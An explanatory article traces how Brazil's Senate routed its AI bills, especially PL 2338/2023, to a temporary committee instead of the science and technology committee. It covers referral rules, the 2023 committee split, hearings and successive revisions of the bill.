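# Brazil's Senate Science and Technology Committee (CCT) and the AI bills

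## What the committee does and how a bill is sent to it

The Comissão de Ciência, Tecnologia, Inovação e Informática (CCT) is the standing committee of Brazil's Federal Senate for science, technology, innovation and informatics (roughly, computing). Neither of the country's two main AI bills came before it, although it seems the natural place for a law on artificial intelligence. The older bill, PL 21/2020 (a *projeto de lei*, or ordinary bill, cited by number and year), reached the Senate from the lower house. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the other, PL 2338/2023. Both went to a temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, and on 10 December 2024 the Senate passed a rewritten PL 2338/2023.

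In the Senate's official logs for Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023) and *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020* (2020), the fields for referrals and rapporteurs list only the CTIA and the Senate floor. Understanding how the science committee could have received neither bill requires knowing who decides where a bill goes and what can move it afterwards.

### From referral to the other house

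Brazil's Congress has two houses, the Chamber of Deputies and the Federal Senate, and an ordinary bill must pass both. The Senate's 81 members do most of the detailed work on bills in committees. There are 16 standing committees organised by subject, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado define participação partidária em comissões permanentes*, plus a Steering Committee (Comissão Diretora) of the seven senators on the Senate's executive board. A senator can be a full member of up to three committees and an alternate on three more. Party leaders settle each party's share of the seats at the start of every odd-numbered year. Chairs serve for two years. For example, FPA's *Agenda do Senado* (2021), a bulletin of the farm caucus, lists the foreign relations committee's February 2021 election of its chair for 2021–22, under article 88 of the Senate's internal rules.

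The Senate can also set up a temporary committee for a single job, as it did with the CTIA. Senator Eduardo Gomes, the CTIA's rapporteur, wrote in his June 2024 report that it dates from 15 August 2023 and was set up at Pacheco's request.

The president of the Senate first issues a referral (*despacho*) that sets which committees will examine a bill and in what order, normally one at a time. In each committee, the chair picks a rapporteur (*relator*), the senator who studies the bill and the proposed amendments and writes a report on what to accept. The committee can hold public hearings in the meantime, and members can ask for extra time to read the report (*vista*). If the committee approves the report, it becomes the committee's formal opinion (*parecer*), and the bill moves on to the next committee or to the floor. Once the floor passes the bill, it goes to the other house for review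 under article 65 of the Constitution. The Chamber is the reviewing house for PL 2338/2023, and the Senate was the reviewing house for PL 21/2020, which started in the Chamber.

A committee can hold a public hearing without having a bill before it. Article 93 of the internal rules (Senado Federal, 1970) allows hearings either to inform a bill that is before the committee or to deal with a matter of relevant public interest. Under the second purpose, the CCT could later hold hearings on AI without having an AI bill to vote on.

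The floor usually has the last vote in the Senate, but article 91 of Senado Federal's *Regimento Interno* (internal rules) lets committees give some matters final approval, which the Senate calls *terminativo*. These are mainly ordinary bills written by a senator, except codes of law. The Senate president, after consulting the party leaders, can also give a committee this power over a bill from the Chamber if a member of Congress proposed the bill and a Chamber committee gave it final approval. A tenth of the senators can still appeal and bring the matter to the floor.

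Committee agendas show whether the committee can decide each bill alone. In Senado Federal's *Pauta da 9ª Reunião* (2026), the CCT's agenda for 6 May 2026, the first three bills are all marked "Terminativo", which means it can. In Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024), PL 2338/2023 and PL 21/2020 are both marked "Não Terminativo". Pacheco's bill, PL 2338/2023, was an ordinary bill by a senator, a type that a committee can decide alone, but the label meant that the full Senate would still have to vote on it, whatever the CTIA concluded.

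### The CCT's mandate and its chairs

Article 104-C of the internal rules lists the subjects on which the CCT gives opinions. The compiled text in Senado Federal's *Resolução nº 93, de 1970* (1970) has both the old wording and the wording in force since June 2023. AI does not appear by name in either. Several items come close to it:

- Item I covers scientific and technological development and technological innovation.
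- Item II covers national policy on science, technology, innovation and informatics.
- Item V covers intellectual property, which would take in disputes over the works that companies use to train AI systems.
- Item VI covers scientific and technological creations, informatics and support for research, along with nuclear activities and radioactive materials.
- Item VIII covers "regulation, control and ethical questions" in research and development, technological innovation and informatics.

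The remaining items cover how the sector is organised, cooperation agreements with other countries, and "other related matters". Item VIII is probably the best fit for a bill that regulates AI. But article 104-C only lists the subjects on which the committee may give an opinion. Whether the committee receives a particular bill depends on the referral.

The CCT has 17 full members and 17 alternates, according to the membership list in Senado Federal's *Comissão de Ciência, Tecnologia, Inovação e Informática*. It is a mid-sized committee; the two largest, on constitutional and economic affairs, have 27 members each. Rodrigo Cunha of Alagoas chaired the CCT in 2021–22. Carlos Viana, of the Podemos party in Minas Gerais, followed in 2023–24 and is named as chair on the covers of Senado Federal's *Relatório de Atividades 2023* (2023) and *Relatório de Atividades 2024* (2024). Soraya Thronicke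 was his vice-chair in 2024. On 19 February 2025 the committee elected Flávio Arns, of the PSB in Paraná, as chair, and in April it chose Hamilton Mourão, a former vice-president of Brazil, as vice-chair.

Viana was chair for the whole time the CTIA existed, and also when the CCT lost part of its jurisdiction.

### The 2023 split

Until June 2023 the committee's name also included the word *Comunicação*, and its mandate covered the press, broadcasting and broadcasting licences. The Senate then moved those subjects to a new standing committee for communication and digital law, the Comissão de Comunicação e Direito Digital (CCDD). The change took eight days and is logged in Senado Federal's *Projeto de Resolução do Senado n° 63, de 2023* (2023). The main AI bill went through the same manoeuvres on the floor a year and a half later.

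The Steering Committee filed the draft resolution on 29 May. Leaders of two party blocs requested **urgency**, which lets the floor consider a matter without waiting for committees to finish. On 6 June the floor approved the request, and Eduardo Gomes, the floor rapporteur, immediately delivered an opinion in place of the constitution and justice committee (CCJ). He proposed a **substitute** (*substitutivo*), an amendment that replaces the whole text. When senators approved it, the original draft and the other amendments became **moot** (*prejudicado*), meaning that they lapsed because of another decision. A substitute also goes through a supplementary round, in which the Steering Committee writes out the new text and senators can amend it once more. No one proposed amendments in this round, so the text counted as adopted without a further vote.

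The original draft proposed a committee on communication only. Gomes accepted an amendment by Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo that added "digital law". Viana asked the Senate to take the draft off the agenda and, in a separate request, to postpone the debate. The draft came off the agenda on 30 May, which made the postponement request moot, but it returned a week later. In the opinion of 6 June, Gomes recommended rejecting an amendment from Viana and another from Senator Daniella Ribeiro, which the log lists under the label "IA", the Portuguese abbreviation for AI. Both became moot when the floor approved the substitute. The label suggests that at least one senator wanted the reorganisation to deal with AI explicitly, but the final text does not mention AI.

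Article 104-G, also in Senado Federal's *Resolução nº 93, de 1970* (1970), contains the new committee's mandate. Set against article 104-C, it gives this division:

| Subject | CCT before June 2023 | CCT since | CCDD since |
|---|---|---|---|
| National policy on science, technology, innovation and informatics | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intellectual property | Yes | Yes | No |
| Regulation and ethics of research, innovation and informatics | Yes | Yes | No |
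| National communication policy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regulation and ethics of communication | Yes | No | Yes |
| Press, broadcasting and broadcasting licences | Yes | No | Yes |
| Digital law, social networks, internet | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

Digital law, in the last row, did not move from the CCT, whose old mandate had never included it under that name. It was a new, broad heading. A bill on AI could go to the CCT as informatics or to the CCDD as digital law, and the two articles do not determine which.

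Gomes, whom the CCDD elected as its first chair on 14 June 2023, knew that the boundary was open to dispute. In the transcript of that meeting, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023), Gomes recalls someone objecting that digital law belonged in another committee, and asking in reply on what basis, since the Senate's stenographers had never recorded the term. Gomes attributed the committee's name to fake news, the power of platforms and how much of life happens through phones, listed AI among the overlapping themes in technology debates, and promised to work with other committees, including Viana's. At that meeting, two months before the CTIA existed, Gomes also mentioned being rapporteur of the new legal framework for AI.

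### Joint processing

A bill's route can also change if the president of the Senate orders joint processing (*tramitação conjunta*) of several bills on a related subject, under article 48 of the internal rules. The bills then move together under one rapporteur. On 21 February 2024 the president joined ten AI bills and sent them to the CTIA. Two were separated from the group that June at Senator Chico Rodrigues's request. When the full Senate passed the substitute to PL 2338/2023 in December, the other seven, including PL 21/2020, became moot and were archived.

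A committee can therefore lose a bill without anyone voting against the bill or the committee, because a bill that joins a package goes wherever the package goes. Marcos Pontes, a senator and CCT member, proposed new rules on joint processing in July 2023. The only step logged in Senado Federal's *Projeto de Resolução do Senado n° 74, de 2023* (2023) is the filing, and the status is still "awaiting referral".

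### How to read a bill's record

Anyone can check a bill's route on the Senate's website. Each bill has a page with a few fields at the top and a dated list of events below, newest first. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 5691, de 2019* (2019), the page for a bill on a national AI policy, is a good example because the bill moved around so much.

The referral field (*Despacho*) has an entry for each decision on where the bill goes. The bill was first referred in October 2019, to the CCT and then the CCJ. In June 2023 it was referred to the CCDD and then the CCJ, with the reason given as "Criação de Comissão" (creation of a committee). In August 2023 it was put into joint processing and sent to the CTIA. The 2019 entry uses the CCT's present name, which the committee only acquired in 2023, so this field is not a reliable source for what a committee was called at the time.

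The rapporteur field (*Relatoria*) lists each rapporteur by committee, with the date and reason the job ended. Senator Rogério Carvalho is listed three times for this bill: until the legislature ended in December 2022, until the new committee took over in June 2023, and then in the CCDD until August 2023. The reason listed for the last is "Audiência de outra Comissão", which means review by another committee. Because a public hearing is also called an *audiência* (*audiência pública*), a *requerimento de audiência* can be either a senator's request for another committee to review a bill or a request for a public hearing with invited guests, and only the rest of the entry shows which.

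The pages of PL 2338/2023 and PL 21/2020 both carry the heading "Tramitação encerrada" (processing closed), though PL 2338/2023 is still pending and PL 21/2020 is not. The decision and destination lines show the difference. For PL 2338/2023 they read "approved by the floor" and "to the Chamber of Deputies", where the Senate sent it on 17 March 2025. For PL 21/2020 they read "moot" and "to the archive".

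The 5 December 2024 entry on the page for PL 2338/2023 labels the approved substitute "Emenda nº 199-CCT", which suggests that the science committee wrote it. The label is almost certainly a clerical error, because the same entry describes a meeting of the temporary committee (CTIA), and later entries list amendment 199 under that committee.

### The Chamber's committee with a similar name

The Chamber of Deputies has its own science committee, the Comissão de Ciência, Tecnologia e Inovação (CCTI). It also took its present form in 2023, when the Chamber split an older committee into one for science and one for communication, according to *Olhar Político Março de 2023* (2023), a bulletin from the tax auditors' association ANFIP. Gomes had chaired the older committee as a deputy.

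The two committees, the Senate's CCT and its counterpart in the Chamber, are easy to confuse in news reports, especially since the Chamber's committee has approved AI legislation. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that on 23 June 2026 the Chamber's committee passed a text by the deputy David Soares that merges three bills on consumers and AI. The text would require companies to tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system, and would let consumers ask for a person to review an automated decision, such as a refusal of credit. None of this went through the Senate's CCT. The abbreviation also has more than one meaning. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 27ª Reunião* (2025), the Senate committee's agenda for a hearing on 22 October 2025, uses "CCT" both for the committee and for the National Council of Science and Technology, a government advisory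 body that the committee had invited.

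## How the AI bills were sent elsewhere, 2019 to 2023

The CCT received one AI bill, and probably two, before the main bills arrived. It had PL 5691/2019 for more than three and a half years and never voted on it. None of the three bills that later reached the Senate went to the committee.

| Bill | Proposed by | Subject | First destination | What the CCT did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL 5051/2019 | Senator Styvenson Valentim | Principles for the use of AI | Probably the CCT | Approved a hearing but did not hold it |
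| PL 5691/2019 | Senator Styvenson Valentim | National AI policy | CCT, October 2019 | Received a report but did not vote |
| PL 21/2020 | Deputy Eduardo Bismarck | Foundations, principles and guidelines for AI | No committee until August 2023 | Nothing |
| PL 872/2021 | Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo | Ethical framework and guidelines for AI | Senate floor, May 2021 | Nothing |
| PL 2338/2023 | Senator Rodrigo Pacheco | Rights, risk levels and supervision | No committee until August 2023 | Nothing |

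### The bills that started in the CCT

The referral of PL 5691/2019 gave the final decision to the CCJ, so the CCT's opinion would only have been a first step. According to the Senado Federal's log of the bill, no senator proposed amendments in the week allowed for them. Rogério Carvalho, a Workers' Party (PT) senator from Sergipe, became the bill's rapporteur in December 2019. Five days later he asked for a public hearing, which the committee approved on 12 February 2020.

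The next entry in the log is from 24 March 2022, more than two years later, when the committee dropped the hearing at Carvalho's own request. The pandemic reached Brazil soon after the committee approved the hearing and probably caused much of the delay, though no reason appears in the log.

On 13 April 2022, Carvalho delivered a report recommending that the committee approve the bill with one amendment. The committee put the bill on its agenda for 29 June, but removed it that day so that Carvalho could re-examine it. The same day, Senator Carlos Portinho asked the Senate to join PL 5691/2019 to three other AI bills that were already being considered together. The log records no link between the two events, though they may well be connected. Portinho's request lapsed when the legislature ended, and in March 2023 the CCT assigned the bill to Carvalho again.

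The bill left for the new CCDD on 22 June 2023. The president's order cites official letter no. 1 of 2023, in which the CCDD's chair, Gomes, asked for bills to be re-referred. Gomes had held the post for only eight days. The letter may not have singled out AI, since the Senate's secretariat asked the CCT to hand over several items at once. The CCDD hardly worked on the bill either. It received the bill on 28 June, named Carvalho rapporteur on 13 July and sent the file back to the Senate's legislative secretariat the same day.

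The early route of PL 5051/2019, Valentim's other bill, is less certain. In 2019 Carvalho requested a hearing to inform both bills, which suggests that the CCT had both. In May 2021 the floor agenda listed PL 5051/2019 alongside PL 872/2021, and in February 2022 the Senate president formally joined the two. When the CCT dropped its hearing a month later, the request mentioned only PL 5691/2019, which would fit with PL 5051/2019 having already left the committee.

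### PL 872/2021 goes straight to the floor

Veneziano's bill skipped the committee stage. He introduced it on 12 March 2021, and its first referral, on 25 May, was to the floor. The referral, recorded in Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 872, de 2021* (2021), cites Act no. 7 of the Steering Committee, which let the Senate work remotely during the pandemic. Gomes became floor rapporteur, and the bill was on the next day's agenda.

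Senators filed 17 amendments by the deadline of 2 p.m. on 26 May, and the bill came off the agenda. On 27 May the floor approved a request from Gomes and other senators for a special debate, which took place on 16 July. Senator Eduardo Girão, who chaired it, explained the reason in Senado Federal's *81ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2021), the transcript. The original bill mainly sought to bring international ethical guidelines into Brazilian law, especially the Montreal Declaration and the recommendations of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The amendments went much further. They covered, among other things:

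- protecting jobs and training young people and adults;
- limiting false news and hate speech;
- public investment in innovation;
- including people with disabilities;
- making AI models traceable and transparent;
- civil liability for the decisions of AI systems.

The debate served much the same purpose as a committee hearing. The Senate invited twelve guests and gave each five minutes to speak. Five came from the federal government and its data protection authority, and four from technology business associations. Luis Felipe Monteiro, the federal secretary for digital government, praised the bill's ethical principles but wanted more public discussion and warned against limits that would hold back development. Henrique Miguel, of the science ministry, thought Brazil needed regulation beyond its data protection law. Senator Esperidião Amin proposed writing a periodic review into the law.

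Amin also called the session the start of a necessary discussion of AI, at least in that legislature. The CCT could have started that discussion a year and a half earlier if it had held the hearing it approved in February 2020.

### The Chamber's bill and Rodrigo Cunha's requests

At the July debate Girão mentioned that the Chamber had recently begun handling PL 21/2020 under urgency. The Chamber's finished text is dated about eleven weeks later, 30 September 2021. Its official summary describes a law of "foundations, principles and guidelines" for developing and applying AI. In Senado Federal's *5ª* (2023), the transcript of the CTIA's fifth meeting, Fabrício da Mota Alves, a member of Brazil's National Data Protection Council, says the Chamber held several public hearings and changed the text along the way.

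Mota Alves, who had by then helped write the rival draft, mildly criticized the Chamber's bill as a reflection of the knowledge and interests of a particular moment, and described the later draft as more mature in both its rules and its approach to legislating. Mota Alves also objected to a "climate of antagonism" in which people ranked the two texts against each other. As a co-author of the later draft, Mota Alves had an interest in presenting it as an improvement, but the objection shows that by 2023 many people saw the two texts as competitors.

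Business interests wanted the Senate to move quickly. On 25 November 2021 the parliamentary front for entrepreneurship, a cross-party caucus, wrote to ask the Senate's leadership to refer PL 21/2020 and the Senate to pass it. The Senate's log shows no action on the bill until 3 February 2022, more than four months after the date of the Chamber's text.

Rodrigo Cunha, then the CCT's chair, made two requests for the committee to review the bills. The first, no. 2162/2021, dated 13 October 2021, concerned PL 872/2021. Two days later the request was waiting for a place on the floor agenda, and no vote on it appears in the log. The second, no. 2282/2021, dated 22 November, concerned PL 21/2020, which the Senate had not yet formally begun to process.

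On 3 February 2022, when that processing began, the president joined PL 21/2020 to PL 872/2021 and PL 5051/2019. The order cited a request Valentim had made the previous May, but that request was only to join the two Senate bills. All three bills returned to the secretariat that supports the president and the floor, and none went to a committee.

By 4 March 2022 Cunha's second request was waiting for a vote. More than 17 months later, on 16 August 2023, the president sent the bills to the CTIA and declared the request moot. Senators never voted on whether the CCT should examine PL 21/2020, but the effect was the same as if they had rejected the request.

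### The commission of jurists and its draft

Meanwhile, the Senate president had issued Act no. 4 of 2022, which created a commission of outside jurists to help prepare a substitute for PL 5051/2019, PL 21/2020 and PL 872/2021. The commission's mandate did not include PL 5691/2019, presumably because that bill was still in the CCT. Mota Alves credited Gomes and Pacheco with the initiative.

Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, was its rapporteur. Besides Mota Alves, the members included Bruno Bioni, founder of the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil, and the law professors Juliano Maranhão and Thiago Sombra. The commission held public hearings and an international seminar. The Senate attached the commission's final report to the three bills on 8 December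 2022. The report fills more than 900 pages of the official journal.

Mendes explained the draft to the CTIA in October 2023, in the meeting that Senado Federal transcribed. She gave two examples of what it was meant to prevent. Amazon had built a hiring system that discriminated against women because it learned from past decisions that favoured men. In Brazil, a survey by Pablo Nunes had found that 90% of the people arrested through facial recognition were black. She argued that AI systems learn from flawed data and will make mistakes, so the law must give people a way to find and correct them.

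The draft combined two kinds of regulation. The rights-based part would give people affected by AI the right to know that they are dealing with an AI system, to get an explanation of the criteria it used, to contest decisions with significant legal effects, and to have a human take part in the decision. They would also have rights to non-discrimination, privacy and data protection. A company or a person would always be responsible for what an AI system does, never the system.

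The risk-based part set stricter rules for more dangerous uses. A facial recognition system, which can put someone in prison, carries more risk than a spam filter. Article 17 listed the high-risk uses. The draft also contained governance measures, such as keeping documentation, testing a system's accuracy and robustness, managing its data and making its results explainable.

The draft proposed what Mendes called a hybrid system of enforcement. A central authority would coordinate how the law is applied, and existing regulators would keep their role in their own sectors. Mendes thought the law needed the central authority to keep its principles consistent and the sectoral regulators to apply them.

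The Chamber's bill, according to its official summary, sets out principles and guidelines. The jurists' draft gave more attention to specific rights, duties that rise with risk, and a body to supervise them. Mota Alves nonetheless insisted that the commission had worked from the Chamber's text and improved it. The commission could have done so and still produced a different kind of law.

The choice of jurists may also have weakened the CCT's claim to the subject. All the members named above worked in law or data protection, and the problems Mendes described were discrimination, due process and liability. A bill about those problems looks less like science policy than one about research and innovation would. This is an inference, and no document gives it as a reason for keeping the bill from the CCT.

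### From the draft to PL 2338/2023

The report drew a cautious response from the software industry. The business letters listed in Senado Federal's log include three from early 2023:

- On 13 February the software companies' association ABES and a second organisation asked the Senate not to vote on the report before a broad public consultation. The log calls the second organisation MCB, which is probably a slip for MBC, the business group Movimento Brasil Competitivo.
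- On the same day ABES sent the business sector's position on the report.
- On 23 March ABES sent comments on the report as a contribution to AI regulation.

In 2021 the entrepreneurship caucus pressed for a quick vote on the Chamber's bill, and in 2023 ABES wanted the Senate to slow down on the jurists' text. The letters suggest that parts of the business world were more comfortable with the Chamber's version, but because they come from different organisations, they do not prove that business changed its mind about speed.

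The commission's mandate was to prepare a substitute for bills already in the Senate, but Pacheco turned the draft into a new bill, PL 2338/2023, and filed it on 3 May 2023. Because this bill started in the Senate, the Senate has the last word on any changes the Chamber makes. If the Senate had rewritten PL 21/2020 instead, the text would have gone back to the Chamber for the final decision on the changes. Pacheco may have had this in mind, but the logs do not record his reason.

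The bill had no referral for the next 15 weeks. The Senate's log lists it as "awaiting referral" from the day Pacheco filed it. The only entry before August is from 13 July, when Senator Jorge Kajuru asked the Senate to join PL 5691/2019, then in the CCDD, with PL 2338/2023 and PL 21/2020.

The Senate then settled the matter in two days. On 15 August Pacheco requested a temporary committee, the floor approved it, and the Senate president named 13 full members and 13 alternates. Senado Federal's *Requerimento n° 722, de 2023* (2023) defines the committee's task as examining the bills connected with the jurists' final report. The order naming the members added any new bills on regulating AI to that task. The committee had 120 days, a limit the Senate later extended several times.

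On 16 August the CTIA met for the first time and elected Carlos Viana as chair by acclamation, with Marcos Pontes as vice-chair and Gomes as rapporteur. The same day, citing Kajuru's request, the president joined six bills and sent them to the CTIA. They were the five in the table above and PL 3592/2023, Cunha's bill on using AI to recreate the images and voices of people who have died.

### Why the bills bypassed the CCT

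The pandemic rules are a documented reason for the handling of PL 872/2021 only. The February 2022 order that joined PL 21/2020 to the other bills does not cite them. They would have been a weak reason by then, because the CCT met in March 2022, partly in person, and was working on PL 5691/2019. They cannot explain the handling of PL 2338/2023.

Pacheco's control of referral explains more about how the bills avoided the CCT. He became president of the Senate in February 2021, before any of the three later bills reached it. As president he could choose a bill's committees or leave it without one, and he set the floor agenda, where Cunha's requests were waiting. He created the commission of jurists, filed its draft as his own bill and asked for the CTIA. These actions are on record, but they don't establish his motive. Other senators also contributed, since Valentim and Kajuru asked for joint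 processing and the floor approved the temporary committee.

PL 5691/2019 went to the CCDD under the resolution that created that committee, and the stated reason was overlapping mandates. The same explanation is plausible for the main bills but undocumented. Pacheco filed PL 2338/2023 less than four weeks before the Steering Committee proposed splitting the CCT, and he may have held the bill back until the new committees were in place. After the split, an ordinary referral could easily have sent a bill through the CCT, the CCDD and the CCJ in turn, each with its own rapporteur and report. A temporary committee avoided these successive reviews and the question of which committee should go first.

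The best-supported explanation in the documents is a wish to deal with all the bills in one place. This is close to the stated purpose of Pacheco's request, and the stated reason for the joint-processing order of February 2022 was the bills' related subject. But it explains only why the Senate put the bills together. The Senate president could have sent them all to the CCT, which already had a report on one of them, or to the CCT and then the CCJ. None of the documents explains why they had to go to a new body.

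The CTIA's two most important posts went to the heads of the two standing committees with the best claims to the subject, Viana of the CCT and Gomes of the CCDD. This looks like a compromise that spared the Senate from choosing between the committees, although no record describes it as a deal. It may also explain why Viana, unlike Cunha, did not ask in 2023 for the CCT to review the main bills, since he would be chairing the discussion either way.

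Viana's post did not give the CCT a vote on the bills, and the committee issued no opinion. Cunha and Carvalho, the two senators who had done most to get the CCT to examine AI bills, joined the CTIA only as alternates. The job of writing the text went to Gomes, who had been the floor rapporteur for PL 872/2021 and had helped set up the commission of jurists.

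## How the temporary committee heard, rewrote and passed the bill

The CTIA worked on the bill for almost sixteen months instead of the planned 120 days. It held 14 public hearings, and Gomes, the rapporteur, released seven versions of the bill. All of them kept the jurists' combination of rights, risk levels and a central coordinator. Gomes gradually loosened the duties and made the most disputed cuts in the eight days before the committee voted.

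### The members

Senado Federal's *Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* lists the 13 full members, the 13 alternates and every replacement. Several of these senators had their own bills in the package, including the full members Valentim, Veneziano and Chico Rodrigues. Flávio Arns, who later chaired the CCT, was an alternate.

Between 2 and 5 December 2024, the week of the vote, the party blocs replaced three full members and two alternates. Three of the five newcomers (Humberto Costa, Randolfe Rodrigues and Beto Faro) belong to the PT, President Lula's party. The blocs may have wanted reliable votes for the government, although one of the departing senators, Fabiano Contarato, was also from the PT. Alessandro Vieira, who wrote more of the accepted amendments than anyone else, gave up his seat as an alternate on the day of the vote.

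### Who testified

The committee held its first ten hearings between 17 October and 1 November 2023. After the opening session with the jurists, it covered universities, basic concepts, health, models of regulation, economic effects, the central legal questions, elections, cybercrime and the use of AI in particular industries. Witnesses named in the Senado Federal's log made 69 appearances. About a third were university professors or researchers. Most of the rest came from government bodies, business associations and research groups working on digital rights.

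No trade union testified in 2023, though the 25 October hearing covered the labour market. No artists testified either, and copyright later became one of the hardest subjects. The committee heard one Indigenous leader, Time'i Awaete of the Assurini do Xingu.

The mix of speakers was different at the four hearings of 2024, where companies and business associations made 15 of the 32 appearances. They made six of the seven at the 1 July hearing on how to classify risk. The union federation CUT testified the next day. On 3 July the committee heard the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat, groups representing children's authors and dubbing artists, Google, and the banking federation Febraban. The last hearing, on 4 September, was about self-regulation. No consumer organisation testified at any of the 14 hearings.

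Senators sometimes gave much higher totals. In April 2024, Gomes spoke of more than 140 public hearings, but the log lists ten. He was probably also counting speakers, seminars and the jurists' sessions.

### Seven texts and a long delay

Gomes presented the first version on 24 April 2024 as a draft for comment, not a formal report. In the transcript, Senado Federal's *15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), he says it combines the Chamber's bill with the jurists' bill. He thanks the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) and the digital-rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) for persuading him to add a chapter on promoting innovation. The government supported the effort, and Alexandre Padilha, Lula's minister for relations with Congress, argued at the meeting that investors needed clear rules.

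The committee took suggestions until 8 May, according to the minutes (Senado Federal, 2024). Business groups called for caution and debate on 3 May in Fórum Empresarial's *Contribuição acerca do Texto Preliminar da CTIA* (2024), which 24 organisations from more than ten sectors signed.

| Date in 2024 | Version | Amendments accepted | Accepted in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Draft for comment | None yet | None yet |
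| 7 June | First formal report | 1 | 3 |
| 18 June | New report | 16 | 13 |
| 4 July | Revised text | 21 | 20 |
| 28 November | Revised text | 26 | 29 |
| 3 December | Revised text | 26 | 58 |
| 5 December | Final committee text | 27 | 58 |

Senators argued about the pace on 18 June. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *16ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), Viana complained that groups that had already testified and proposed 40 amendments now wanted 40 or 50 more. He suspected them of trying to delay the bill, and wanted a vote before the July recess because the committee's term ran out in August. Jaques Wagner, the government's leader in the Senate, agreed and warned that another, much weaker bill, presumably PL 21/2020, might otherwise prevail.

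Marcos Pontes, the vice-chair, had presided over most of the 2023 hearings. He pointed out that the witnesses had discussed Pacheco's original bill, and that Gomes's text was substantially different. The objection was fair, because Gomes's first draft appeared almost six months after those hearings ended. Pontes also saw no need to hurry, because Brazil could copy what worked in other countries and avoid what had failed. The committee agreed to hold more hearings.

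The committee held three of them in the first three days of July. Senators filed 26 amendments on 3 July, and Gomes read out a revised text on 4 July. The committee was due to vote on 9 July. That day Marcos Rogério, a senator from the opposition Liberal Party (PL), asked it to postpone the debate and the vote. The committee postponed the bill without voting on his requests, and Viana declared them moot in November.

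Brasil de Fato, a left-wing news site, blamed the committee's failure to vote on lobbying by technology companies and the CNI, and on resistance from the right. Marcos Rogério's requests are evidence of the resistance, but the lobbying can't be confirmed from the log. The elections probably prolonged the delay. Viana, who was running for mayor of Belo Horizonte, took more than four months' leave, and Pontes chaired the September hearing. When Gomes read the next version on 28 November, the committee was 470 days old and the Senate had extended its term five times.

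### Risk levels and internet platforms

The bill imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, so companies had good reason to want theirs off the high-risk list. In June Gomes revised nearly all the examples on the list so that they would not cover whole sectors. He also cut back the entries on biometric identification, partly in response to an amendment from Viana. He argued that widespread use had shown such systems generally do not cause significant harm.

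Viana's amendment would also have removed credit scoring from the high-risk list. Gomes wrote that credit scoring must remain high-risk because it has serious consequences for people, yet in the same report he rejected an amendment from Vieira to include it. Two weeks later Paula Guedes, speaking for the CDR, asked the committee to put credit scoring back on the list, according to Senado Federal's *18ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). Gomes's reasons and the bill's text had probably become inconsistent in the rush of amendments.

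Guedes supported the June text overall. Besides credit scoring, she mainly criticized the exceptions for policing and criminal justice in the bill's ban on live facial recognition in public places. The CDR wanted no exceptions because it considers the technology ineffective and discriminatory against black people and residents of poor districts.

She also defended the preliminary assessment, a first check of a system's risk level. Critics at the previous day's hearing had compared it to censorship. Guedes replied that it only determined which duties applied and did not stop anyone from developing or using a system. In the November version, Gomes made the check voluntary. Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) records him explaining that incentives would encourage companies to do it anyway. High-risk duties still apply to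 a company that skips the check, but regulators may have to find the system themselves.

Gomes also dropped large-scale use as a criterion for high risk, at the request of Senator Izalci Lucas. He reasoned that developers train most AI systems on large amounts of data, so the criterion could have imposed heavy duties on too many of them.

The fight over internet platforms was more political. The June list included systems that recommend and distribute content on a large scale to keep people online for longer. At the July hearing, Artur Romeu of Reporters Without Borders praised this and a provision that let regulators add other systems because of risks to the integrity of information. He thought Brazil could become the first country to give the right to information its due weight in AI law.

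Viana had insisted in June that the bill had nothing to do with fake news or restrictions on speech. IAB, the Brazilian lawyers' institute, likewise wrote that the July version did not deal with disinformation or social networks. This seems inconsistent with the provisions Romeu described. Gomes had presented the April draft as a way to fight fake news and protect democracy.

In December he took the platforms off the list, acting on amendments from Marcos Rogério, Izalci Lucas and Mecias de Jesus. In Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), he said the entry was too generic and its imprecision could harm freedom of expression. For the same reason he removed the integrity of information, the democratic process and political pluralism from the criteria for identifying new high-risk uses. He also deleted an article on generative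 AI and the integrity of information.

Regulators can still add to the list. Viana tried to remove this power in 2023, but Gomes refused because Congress cannot legislate as fast as the technology changes. In December, Gomes added that a closed list would give an unfair advantage to companies whose dangerous systems were not on it. But he accepted part of an amendment from Mecias de Jesus that strengthens regulators' duty to justify each addition.

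### Copyright, work and the regulator

On 8 April 2024 the bar association, broadcasters, newspapers and music-rights bodies jointly asked the Senate to protect creators in the bill. Gomes agreed that earlier proposals had not gone far enough, and expanded the copyright rules in the April and June versions. Romeu said the June text would require developers to disclose their training data and would let rights holders refuse the use of their work or negotiate payment, individually or collectively.

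In December Gomes accepted one more copyright amendment in full, from Senator Efraim Filho, accepted seven in part and rejected four others. He said the changes balanced the interests of the affected sectors and avoided undue restrictions on authors' rights, but did not explain how they affected the payment rules.

Workers got less, though Gomes gave them their own section in the bill and took the idea of promoting continuous training from an amendment by Contarato. On 3 December, Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) endorsed the November text but regretted setbacks for workers' rights and for the constitutional promise of protection against automation. Gomes rejected three amendments to the section, proposed by Marcos Rogério and the PT's Humberto Costa and Rogério Carvalho. He said that the text offered minimum guarantees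 and only guided public policy, and that the executive should develop the subject further.

There is less evidence of consumer groups' involvement, although Gomes named the consumer institute Idec among his contributors. He left liability for harm to the existing Civil Code and Consumer Defence Code. In June he accepted amendments from Vieira and Carvalho that shift the burden of proof when the injured party is at a disadvantage.

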